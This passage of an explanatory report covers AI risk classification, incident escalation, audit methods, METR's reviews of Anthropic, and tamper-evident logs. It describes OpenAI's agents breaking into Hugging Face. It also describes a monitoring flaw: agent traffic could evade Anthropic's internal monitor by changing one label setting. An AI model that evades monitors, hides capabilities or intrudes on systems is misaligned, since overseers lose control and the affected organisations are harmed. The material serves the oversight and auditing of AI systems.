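### A tool that only sorts job applications

Suppose a company sells employers a tool that only puts job applications into folders. The listed uses, as EU AI Act Docs quotes them, include AI meant "to analyse and filter job applications". The European Commission's *AI Act* page also gives CV-sorting software as an example of high risk. The tool is therefore on the list, and its class depends on whether it profiles applicants and whether the exemption applies.

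The tool is easy to classify in two cases. If it sorts applications by the vacancy named on the form, it closely resembles the exempt school example. If it ranks applicants by suitability, it is high-risk, because ranking is more than a procedural task and judging someone's ability to do a job is profiling.

A version of the tool that sorts applicants by years of relevant experience is much harder to classify. Someone classifying it could argue that it uses fixed categories and facts from the application, and leaves all judgement of suitability to the recruiter. The guidelines partly support this argument, since under them grouping people by characteristics such as age is not necessarily profiling.

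Someone else classifying the tool could reply that deciding what is "relevant" already requires a judgement, such as whether freelance work counts. A recruiter with 400 applications for one post will probably open the "over five years" folder first and may never open the others. The tool would then have influenced who got the job. The guidelines also describe profiling as placing people in categories to predict, among other things, their ability to perform a task.

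The two classifiers disagree about whether counting relevant experience evaluates a person, and whether the tool's purpose includes recruiters' predictable use of the folders. The second classifier has the better case, because the Commission wants a narrow exemption. But the developer defines the intended purpose, so it could strengthen the first classifier's argument by instructing recruiters to open every folder, even though the software would stay the same and recruiters' habits probably would too.

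### How often classifiers agree

In 2023, the German organisation appliedAI tried to classify 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% not to be, and could not decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. Legislators added the four conditions later, so the result does not show how often people would be unsure today. Judging by the sorting tool, the conditions seem to make some systems easier to classify and others harder.

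A study of disagreement needs at least two people to classify the same systems independently. The share of matching answers can be misleading if few systems are high-risk. Suppose two lawyers each mark 10 of 100 systems as high-risk, but only five of those systems are the same. They agree on 90 of the 100 systems, including 85 that neither marked. But they disagree on 10 of the 15 systems that at least one of them marked, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.44.

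Researchers have done this kind of study for single cases. Forrey, Pedersen and Schneider (2007) asked users of a US error-reporting system to rate 27 medication-error scenarios on the NCC MERP index, and found a kappa of 0.61. The raters disagreed fairly often even with a published scale and a written account of each case.

### Testing incident criteria on real incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. They drew up eight criteria from existing laws and from fields such as public health and finance. Some incidents, such as a theft of model weights, trigger escalation at once. Others trigger it if the harm reaches level 4 on a five-level scale and containing it requires international coordination. Near misses can lead to an alert, and the remaining incidents are discarded.

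The researchers applied the criteria to ten documented incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no response. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored cyberattack, but poorly for harm that accumulates. One incident involved sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3, and the case escalated only when the researchers grouped the images as one incident.

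Even then, the written scale did not fully support the decision to escalate. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the deepfakes nor a second incident, psychological harm to chatbot users, reached level 4 in any category of harm. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for combining levels across categories. The decision therefore seems to have depended on judgement that another team might not share. The same researchers also wrote and applied the criteria, and ten chosen incidents can show where the criteria break down but not how often criteria fail in general.

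The paper finds similar gaps in the law. Under SB 53, a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, and the developer may never learn of that harm. Neither SB 53 nor the EU Act has a working rule for adding up small related events, whereas the EU's rules for financial firms require them to combine technical incidents with the same cause. Without such a rule, the 510 wrong decisions about unusual applicants in the earlier loan example would be treated as separate minor complaints, and perhaps not as an incident at all.

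Some harms occur continuously rather than as separate events. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that figure triggered an escalation, the escalation would never end. The researchers propose setting a tolerance and escalating when the rate changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. Someone would first have to decide how much harm is tolerable, and developers would have to count it in the same way.

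Who holds the data also matters. Gomez and Machado point out in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that intelligence services and journalists discovered some state-run influence campaigns that had left no signal in any developer's systems.

### The incentive to classify low

A developer that classifies its own system saves money by choosing the lower class. Let C be the cost of meeting the high-risk requirements, F the cost of being caught with a wrong class, and q the chance of being caught. A developer that cares only about money will choose the lower class when

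q × F < C.

If meeting the requirements costs €300,000 and being caught costs €3 million, claiming the lower risk class is cheaper on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 10%. Removing the grounds for the classification from the public database probably lowers that chance, because rivals, journalists and rejected applicants have less to question.

Developers also have reasons not to classify a system too low. An authority can request the written assessment, and the Act allows fines for developers that misclassify a system to avoid its requirements. Employers who buy a sorting tool may also want to see the assessment, since they could lose the tool if an authority reclassified it. A cautious developer may choose the higher class whenever it is unsure. That protects applicants, but if every developer did so, the class would no longer help authorities decide which systems to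 examine first.

A high rating for a model's capabilities commits the developer to costly safeguards and may delay a release, but it also advertises that the model is powerful. A "Critical" rating can therefore help the developer as well as hurt it, so outside tests are useful for both high and low ratings.

### Outside evidence for OpenAI's "Critical" rating

In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute published a test of this kind in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong security controls. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), the institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps and, unlike in its earlier networks, left no deliberate way in.

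| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. If the runs were independent, the calculation behind the rule of three gives a 95% lower bound of about 78%. This bound applies only to the network tested, because all 12 runs attacked it.

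The institute concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. The results are strong evidence for the second alternative in OpenAI's definition, a complete attack on a hardened target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that they do not match it perfectly, because a setup error gave the models a head start and no security team was defending the network. The definition does not mention active defenders, but most people would expect a hardened company to have some.

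One simulated network is weak evidence for the definition's first alternative, which concerns many real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a second outside test, is more relevant because it set the model challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the top "Elite" category. The Elite failures do not contradict the rating, because the definition requires only one of its alternatives to be met.

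The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards for its tests. That is the right way to test what a model can do, but the results do not show how often a member of the public could use the released version to break into a company. Finding that out requires a test of the safeguards.

### What to publish with a class

A reader can check a class only if the organisation also publishes the rule, the versions of the rule and the system, who made the assessment, the evidence, and what would change the result. For the simplest version of the sorting tool, with invented details, the developer might write:

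> We class version 2.1 of this tool as not high-risk under Article 6(3)(a) of the EU AI Act, as amended in July 2026. We followed the Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026. The tool puts each application in a folder for the vacancy named on the form and uses no other information. Our compliance officer made this assessment on 3 November 2026, and nobody outside the company has checked it. She examined the design documents and 500 test applications, of which the tool filed 498 correctly. We will reassess the tool if it begins to use other information, if a customer connects it to a ranking system, or if the final guidelines differ from the draft.

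The statement includes the grounds for the classification, which developers no longer have to put in the EU database. If a rejected applicant learned that an employer had connected the tool to a ranking system, they would know that the published class no longer applied.

A capability rating needs the same details, plus a statement of whether the tests demonstrated the capability or only failed to rule it out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could cite the UK result, specify which alternative in its definition the result supports, and disclose that the institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

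## Audit findings

In the sample statement about the job-application tool, the developer admitted that nobody outside the company had checked the tool's risk class. An auditor could check it by comparing the tool with the conditions in the EU Act, then report the result as an audit finding. Such findings can be much stronger evidence than a company's own figures. But two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work, so readers need to know what each one examined.

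### From criterion to opinion

ISO 19011, an international guideline for auditing management systems, defines the main terms. The table applies them to an invented audit of a bank's loan system.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The requirement with which the auditor compares the evidence | A loan officer must read every refusal above $50,000 before it goes out |
| Evidence | Records, statements and other information that the auditor can verify | Access logs for 200 such refusals, chosen at random |
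| Finding | The result of the comparison | Officers opened 188 of the files and did not open the other 12 |
| Conclusion, or opinion | The auditor's overall judgement after weighing all the findings | The bank's human review works, except at weekends |

US government auditors also look for the cause and effect of a problem. Here the cause might be that no loan officer works at weekends. The effect is that about 6% of these refusals went out unread (95% confidence interval: about 3% to 10%).

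An audit's result can depend on the criterion chosen. If the bank's policy required only that officers have access to each file, the same logs could support a finding of full compliance. Upstart and its monitor, by contrast, had plenty of evidence but no shared criterion for how much accuracy a fairer model may lose.

Few accepted audit criteria exist for the most advanced AI models, so auditors often start from the developer's claims. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify those claims and also to judge each company against its own safety policies, the applicable regulations and the industry's best practice. They would let auditors choose their own measures, which would keep a company from picking one it expects to pass.

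### Limited and reasonable assurance

Professional accountants use an international standard, ISAE 3000, to check information other than past financial accounts. It offers two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, then gives an opinion in positive form, for example that the bank's reported escalation rate is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, the auditor does less, often little more than questioning staff and checking whether the figures look plausible. The auditor then states only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the rate is materially wrong.

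A hurried reader could take both the limited and the reasonable assurance statements as approval, although the auditor who gave limited assurance may not have opened any case files. Even reasonable assurance is high rather than absolute, and the standard sets no percentage for either level.

"Material" means large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the information. Suppose the auditor treats errors of less than two percentage points as immaterial. If the bank reports an escalation rate of 20% and the auditor calculates 19%, the auditor will report no material error. That margin may be reasonable for an escalation rate, but it would be useless for checking an error rate of 1%.

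### Audits and other kinds of check

Companies often use "audit" for any outside test, but the word covers less than that.

| Activity | Question | Usual result | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How well does the system do a task? | A score | Whether the score is good enough |
| Red-team exercise | Can an attacker make the system fail? | A list of weaknesses | How many other weaknesses exist |
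| Audit | Does the system or organisation meet a stated criterion? | Findings and an opinion | Anything the criterion leaves out |
| Certification | Does it meet a published standard? | A certificate, usually with an expiry date | How it performs on matters outside the standard |

An auditor can use an evaluation or a red-team exercise as evidence. For example, Irregular's score of 30% for GPT-6 Astra on medium-difficulty challenges is an evaluation result that would support an audit finding if someone compared it with a limit set in advance. A certificate may cover something other than the product. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, has shown that its management system meets that standard, but its loan model could still be inaccurate.

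### What "no material issues found" can mean

Two audit firms could both report "no material issues found" for the same language model, even if one spent two weeks testing the public version and the other spent a year inside the company.

| | Two weeks with the public model | A year inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | How one version answers the auditors' prompts | Training, monitoring, internal use and release decisions |
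| Access | The same as a customer's | Internal systems, records and staff |
| Answers checked, with no serious failure | 3,000 | 300,000, including a random sample of real use |
| 95% upper bound on the failure rate | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| Failures that the bound still allows in 10 million answers | 10,000 | 100 |

The bounds come from the rule of three. The bound for the two-week test applies only to the kinds of prompt the auditors chose, and real users may ask quite different things.

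The two-week auditors would miss some faults however many prompts they sent, because the public model's answers would not reveal them. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had one employee spend three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes one such flaw that METR found. The system monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and changing a single setting altered the label, so an agent's traffic could bypass the monitoring altogether.

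The shorter test may better protect auditors' independence. Auditors who spend a year in a company's offices may make friends there, hope for a job or depend on the next contract. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating staff, imposing a waiting period before an auditor may join the company, and having colleagues who work elsewhere review the findings. Each measure has a drawback. Rotation, for example, removes the people who have just learned how the company's systems work.

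Both findings can also go out of date. According to Brundage and colleagues, an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks because developers adjust the models and the surrounding software, and users change their behavior. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds. The firm that tested the public model could write that its finding applies to version 4.2 at standard settings. The firm inside the company would need to list more assumptions, since a change to the monitoring or to an agent's permissions could invalidate its finding even if the model stayed the same.

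### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell a short test from a deep investigation.

| Level | What the auditor does | What the conclusion can support | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company | Mainly statements about a particular system | A starting point for frontier AI in general |
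| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company more broadly | Statements about risk across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer of the company's statements on trust and covers more of its systems and processes | Broader and more confident statements, though deception remains possible | Research and pilots, because it is not yet feasible |
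| AAL-4 | Can verify enough to detect a company that is trying to mislead | That no materially significant deception took place | Research and pilots, because it is not yet feasible |

They define "frontier AI" as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best. In January 2026, they called AAL-1 the peak of current practice.

An auditor at AAL-1 can discover that a model performs worse than the developer claims, but may never know if the developer supplies a specially prepared version or leaves out an embarrassing test result. At AAL-2, the auditor can check the developer's statements against internal records and staff accounts, which makes false statements harder to maintain. A company determined to deceive could still keep a second set of records. Even an AAL-4 audit would not prove a model safe, because an honest company can be wrong about its own model.

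Critics can object to the cost of audits, which take up engineers' and lawyers' time and may delay other work. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a dedicated liaison at each company. Brundage and colleagues would automate procedures where possible, and they want insurers and government buyers to reward companies for accepting audits. These rewards would change who has a reason to pay for an audit but would not make it cheaper. An auditor who depends on the company's fees would also still have a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

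Auditors are also scarce. Few people understand both these models and auditing, and many of those who do have worked for the developers. Brundage and colleagues recommend combining several organisations' expertise, accrediting auditors and creating an "auditor of auditors" similar to the PCAOB, the US body that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Charnock and colleagues point out that banning anyone with past ties to a developer would exclude too much of a small pool, so they would rely mainly on disclosing and managing those ties.

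Confidentiality is the most serious objection, because an auditor may see training methods that rivals want or security details that attackers could use. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read it on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement, or an AI system could analyse it and pass on only the results. This answers the fear of leaks well, but outside readers may still receive a conclusion without the evidence for it.

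### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show what such readers receive in practice. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) includes a long argument about misalignment, meaning an AI model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. Anthropic divides the argument into eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities and that unknown, severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Other claims concern the chance that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

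Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July 2026. A company could truthfully summarise this as "an independent reviewer agreed", but that would omit almost everything useful in the review.

The reviewers agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This affects how long the conclusion lasts, since a risk kept low by monitoring may stay low when the next model arrives, while a risk that is low because the model cannot do much damage may rise with every improvement. Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might have stronger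 hidden abilities than it believes. METR's agreement should therefore not be taken to cover models trained after July.

Jurkovic and colleagues also doubted the methods. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's approach would detect a higher risk if there were one. A reassuring report is weak evidence if the company would probably have produced it even if the risk were high. For example, a reader might be 90% sure that the risk is low before reading the report. If the company's methods would produce a reassuring report in 95% of low-risk cases and 80% of high-risk cases, reading it should raise the reader's confidence only to about 91%. If they would produce one in only 10% of high-risk cases, confidence should rise to about 99%.

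The reviewers had read the internal version of the report, which contains examples Anthropic withheld from the public. These examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since an account of how monitoring fails could help someone evade it. But the omission also made the safeguards look better, and only someone with access to both versions could notice this.

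METR's access was still narrow. Jurkovic and colleagues based the review solely on the internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. The reviewers kept all their conclusions, although they clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology after Anthropic's comments. Anthropic had supplied other materials, as well as redacted and unredacted drafts, for an earlier and smaller exercise, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

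Anthropic announced wider access five days before the October review appeared, so the announcement was not a reply to METR's criticism. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety and wants evaluators to examine the material and share their conclusions. The October review began earlier and was done without this access.

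METR had judged a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and discovered that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A simple pass or fail could not have recorded both METR's agreement with the conclusion and its criticism of the report.

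### More access and less published evidence

On 5 November, METR published a much deeper review of Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models that existed on 15 July. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold by then.

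Readers can check little of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the companion to that review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

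| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | The internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other data |
| Anthropic's rights over publication | To veto the review or redact any part | To redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic redacted | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR had better grounds for its opinion in November, but readers had to take more of it on trust. METR acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different conclusion from it, and outsiders can't test that without seeing the evidence.

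The terms Anthropic announced in October would limit such redactions. Сизов (2026) quotes them in the Ukrainian press article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Under these terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication and may demand redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. The November assessment describes a much broader right to redact anything non-public. Later reports will show whether the narrower terms apply in practice.

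An auditor's independence matters more when readers cannot see the evidence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers "No". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI developers' staff. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's powers at any time.

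The ties do not show that METR softened its findings, and the harsh wording of the October review suggests that it was willing to criticise. The third argument is harder to answer, because Anthropic granted METR's access voluntarily, whereas a bank cannot send its government examiners away. A promise not to veto a report also gives less assurance if the company can end the arrangement before the next report.

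### Embedded assessments and what to publish

METR's new access is an example of an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators have roughly an employee's access and usually work in the developer's offices. Charnock and colleagues compare it with practice in other industries. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, and a US banking regulator keeps examiners on site at the largest banks. Embedded evaluators can check documents, working systems and staff accounts against one another, which may reveal errors in any of them.

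The early assessments were small. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. OpenAI had planned for two days but agreed to more visits so that the evaluators could settle open questions. The evaluators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

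Charnock and colleagues set out four ways of telling the public about such an assessment.

| What the public receives | Case for | Case against |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Developers are most willing to take part, and no secrets or weaknesses become public | The public cannot press the developer to fix anything |
| A statement that the assessment took place, with its purpose and dates | The public knows that someone looked, at little risk to the developer | People may mistake taking part for passing |
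| A summary of the scope, access, main findings, limitations and recommendations | Readers can judge how much to trust the findings, and the report takes less work | Readers cannot examine the evidence, and a near miss might be left out because it did no harm |
| A detailed report with methods, evidence and open questions | Readers can separate firm conclusions from tentative ones, and other developers can learn from the mistakes | The report takes longer, exposes more and may lead to disputes over redactions |

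A contract may also contain an exit clause, which lets the developer block publication of the findings as long as the public still learns that the assessment took place. This could persuade reluctant developers to take part, but they would use the clause mostly when the findings were bad. Suppose evaluators complete ten assessments and developers block the four unfavourable ones. The public then sees six reports, all favourable. An exit clause does far less damage if every assessment is announced, because readers then know that four reports are missing and can at least be suspicious.

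Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable, and the evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it accepted and how it planned to carry them out. Serious unresolved problems would go to its board or a similar body and, in extreme cases, to the government. METR's public report on its March pilot describes no such procedure, although Anthropic acted quickly on some serious findings.

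Even a detailed report requires some trust in its authors. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information and did not require it to get their approval before publishing. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. But Charnock and colleagues observe that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgement of what was important.

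### Audit-washing

In *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022), Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warned that a weak audit can be worse than none. Audit-washing means using an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, to give false assurance that a system follows the law or accepted norms. As with greenwashing, a company takes credit for work it has not done.

In January 2021, HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, announced that an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing had found that its assessments worked as advertised with regard to fairness and bias. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected in Fast Company. The auditors had examined only one use of the software, for applicants early in their careers, and had not examined its analysis of applicants' faces, which had drawn much of the criticism and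 which HireVue was dropping. The auditors' finding may have been correct, but HireVue's announcement made it sound much broader.

Goodman and Trehu would ask who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it is done, and how. Fixing the answers in advance makes it harder for a company to narrow the scope or choose an easy criterion after seeing the results. The same applies to legally required audits, such as New York City's bias audits of hiring tools. A contract can also let the auditor publicly correct a misleading summary, which would have helped in HireVue's case.

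A company can avoid audit-washing by including the limits in the sentence that it quotes. If Anthropic advertised the October review with the words "METR agrees that the risk from our models is low", the claim would be true but misleading. A fair version would be only a little longer:

METR's best guess is that the risk from our models was low in July 2026, mainly because their capabilities were limited. METR read our internal report but did not test the models for this review. It did not think our evidence was strong enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

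## How outsiders can check a disclosed figure

Outsiders who want to check a company's figures often have to start from the company's own report, as METR did when it based its October review on a report by Anthropic. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications in a year and reports that "20% of cases were escalated and 0.5% of the rest were wrong". This would mean that its system passed 2,000 applications to loan officers, decided the other 8,000 itself and got 40 of those wrong. The claim is reliable only if five conditions hold.

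| Condition | Example of how the bank could fail it |
|---|---|
| Complete logs | The log omits 600 applications that the system decided during a database fault |
| Fixed definitions | The 2,000 escalations include 500 applications that customers abandoned |
| Stated model version | The bank names version 4.2, but version 4.3 made half of the decisions |
| Unbiased sample | Staff looked for errors only among small, simple loans |
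| Competent reviewers | The reviewers noticed only half of the errors in the files they read |

A reader could not detect any of these failures from the two percentages. Without the abandoned applications, for example, the escalation rate would be about 16%.

Definitions are the easiest condition to check. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) argues that nobody can check a claim about an AI agent until the company names the policy the claim refers to, the cases and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. An auditor can read the bank's written definitions, check that the bank adopted them before seeing the results, and compare them with a few dozen cases.

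### Comparing the log with other records

An auditor can find missing cases by comparing the log with records kept for another purpose. For example, if the bank buys a credit report on every applicant, the auditor can count cases from the credit bureau's invoices. Suppose the bureau billed for 10,600 reports and the log contains 10,000 cases. Some of the other 600 applicants may have withdrawn, and the bank may have ordered some reports twice. But if the system decided all 600 cases and got 10% of them wrong, the true error rate is 100 in 8,600, or 1.2%. The log would then be missing 60 of the 100 errors, even though it is missing less than 6% of the cases.

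The auditor should look up each invoice in the log to find omitted cases, and each log entry among the invoices to find cases that never happened, such as test applications that staff added to lower the error rate. This requires case numbers, dates and invoices, but not the applicants' files. In Utah, patients pay Doctronic and pharmacies receive the prescriptions, so the state could compare the company's monthly counts with payment and pharmacy records.

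A gap between two records does not prove that anyone broke a rule. In Zhao's invented teaching example, an AI agent's log lists three emails, but the mail server, which another team runs, shows four from the agent's account. The agent may have sent the fourth email by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao recommends that the auditor call the fourth email "undecidable" and name the missing record that would settle the matter.

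### Tamper-evident logs

Hash chaining makes later changes to a log detectable. A hash function turns text of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. In a hash chain, each entry's code also depends on the code before it. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, gives the formula

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the entry at position i, hᵢ is its code, ‖ joins two pieces of text and SHA-256 is a standard hash function. If someone changes entry 5,000 from "refused" to "escalated", that entry no longer matches its stored code.

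Someone who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every later code. According to *AuditWeave* (2026), the defence is to lodge the latest code outside the company, for example with an independent timestamping service. A bank could send its regulator one code every evening. The regulator could not reconstruct an applicant's file from this 64-character code. If the bank rewrote its March entries in June, its new codes would not match those the regulator had received.

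A valid hash chain can still be incomplete. If the newest entries are missing, the rest still fit together, and the chain can't show that a case was never logged. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and false entries into a log kept by an AI agent's own software. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

Shaw tested whether a system can keep its log complete when its database crashes or its network fails. The system approves or refuses actions by AI agents, such as issuing refunds. It saves each decision before announcing it, and gives no decision if it cannot save one. Across 70 runs with deliberate faults, covering 155,946 requests, the log contained every decision that a client had received. Shaw also tried a weaker database setting that let the system announce decisions before their records were on disk.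 Crashes then erased the records of seven decisions that clients had already received, yet every hash chain still passed its check. Shaw could detect the loss because the clients had kept their own records.

Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision. On a laptop, the system could make about 58 decisions a second for one customer organisation. At that rate a bank would get through 10,000 applications in about three minutes, so the delay matters mainly for AI agents that take many actions a second. The log also included decisions that reached the client too late to use, so an auditor can't assume that every recorded approval took effect.

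### Re-reviewing a random sample

A complete and unaltered log can still contain many wrong decisions. To check the 0.5%, an auditor has to draw a new sample and have other qualified people read the files, which tests both the bank's sample and its reviewers. The bank should hand over its full list of case numbers before the auditor chooses any, or staff could alter the chosen files. The new reviewers should read the files blind, and planted errors can test them, as with Utah's physicians.

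Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the 8,000 unescalated cases and the reviewers find 3 errors. The estimate is 1%, twice the bank's figure, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the auditor can neither confirm nor refute the bank's claim. If the bank's 0.5% is correct, a sample of this size still has about a 19% chance of containing three or more errors. If the true rate is 2%, it has about a 15% chance of containing three or fewer.

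| Cases checked | Errors found | 95% interval | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 0.2% to 2.9% | Nothing definite about the 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.5% to 1.8% | The bank's figure is only just possible |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.6% to 1.5% | The bank's figure is too low |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.2% to 0.9% | The bank's figure is plausible, and the rate is below 1% |

A sample of about 2,000 files is usually enough to tell an error rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. Reading them would take 500 hours at 15 minutes a file. But if the true rate is 1%, about one sample in four will by chance contain too few errors to refute the bank's figure. Telling 0.5% from 0.6% would mean reading most of the 8,000 files, and few readers need that much precision.

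The bank's own figure may also be an estimate. If its reviewers found 5 errors in 1,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%, so an auditor who later finds an error rate of 1% has not contradicted them. The bank can avoid the apparent conflict by publishing the interval with its figure.

### AI models as reviewers

An AI model can read all 8,000 decisions far faster than people can. Kellogg and colleagues recommend that hospitals have AI models screen outputs frequently and have people review the cases the models flag.

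Suppose the bank's 0.5% error rate is correct, and an AI reviewer catches 90% of the 40 errors but also flags 2% of the correct decisions. It would flag 36 wrong decisions and about 159 correct ones. If the bank published this result without human checks, it would report an error rate of 2.4%, almost five times the true rate.

People who read the 195 flagged cases would find the 36 errors there but not the four that the AI reviewer missed, so they also need to read a random sample of the unflagged cases. If they read 1,000 of those and find no errors, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 23 missed errors. The total is then at most about 59, or 0.7% of the 8,000 decisions. This takes 1,195 human readings and gives a more precise result than 2,000 human readings without the AI reviewer would.

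This calculation holds only while the AI reviewer stays as good as it was when people checked it. An unannounced update or a new kind of application could make it worse. If people read only flagged cases, they will not notice if the AI reviewer starts missing more errors. In *Best Practice* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, calls for comparing AI judgements with human ones on a representative sample and suggests periodic human review. It also suggests using several AI judges and measuring how often they agree. Agreement is weaker evidence if the judges are similar models, since they may make the same mistakes.

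### Tests in secure hardware

The bank writes the version number in its own log, so outsiders cannot confirm from the log alone which model made a decision. Knowing the model's name may not be enough either. The International Network warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on the provider, for example because one provider has reduced the model's numerical precision to save money.

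Secure hardware can provide stronger evidence. An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected part of a computer whose memory the hardware encrypts so that even the computer's operator cannot read it. When software starts in the enclave, the chip signs a hash of the software with a key that the manufacturer vouches for, a process called attestation. An outsider can compare the signed hash with the hash of the software they expected.

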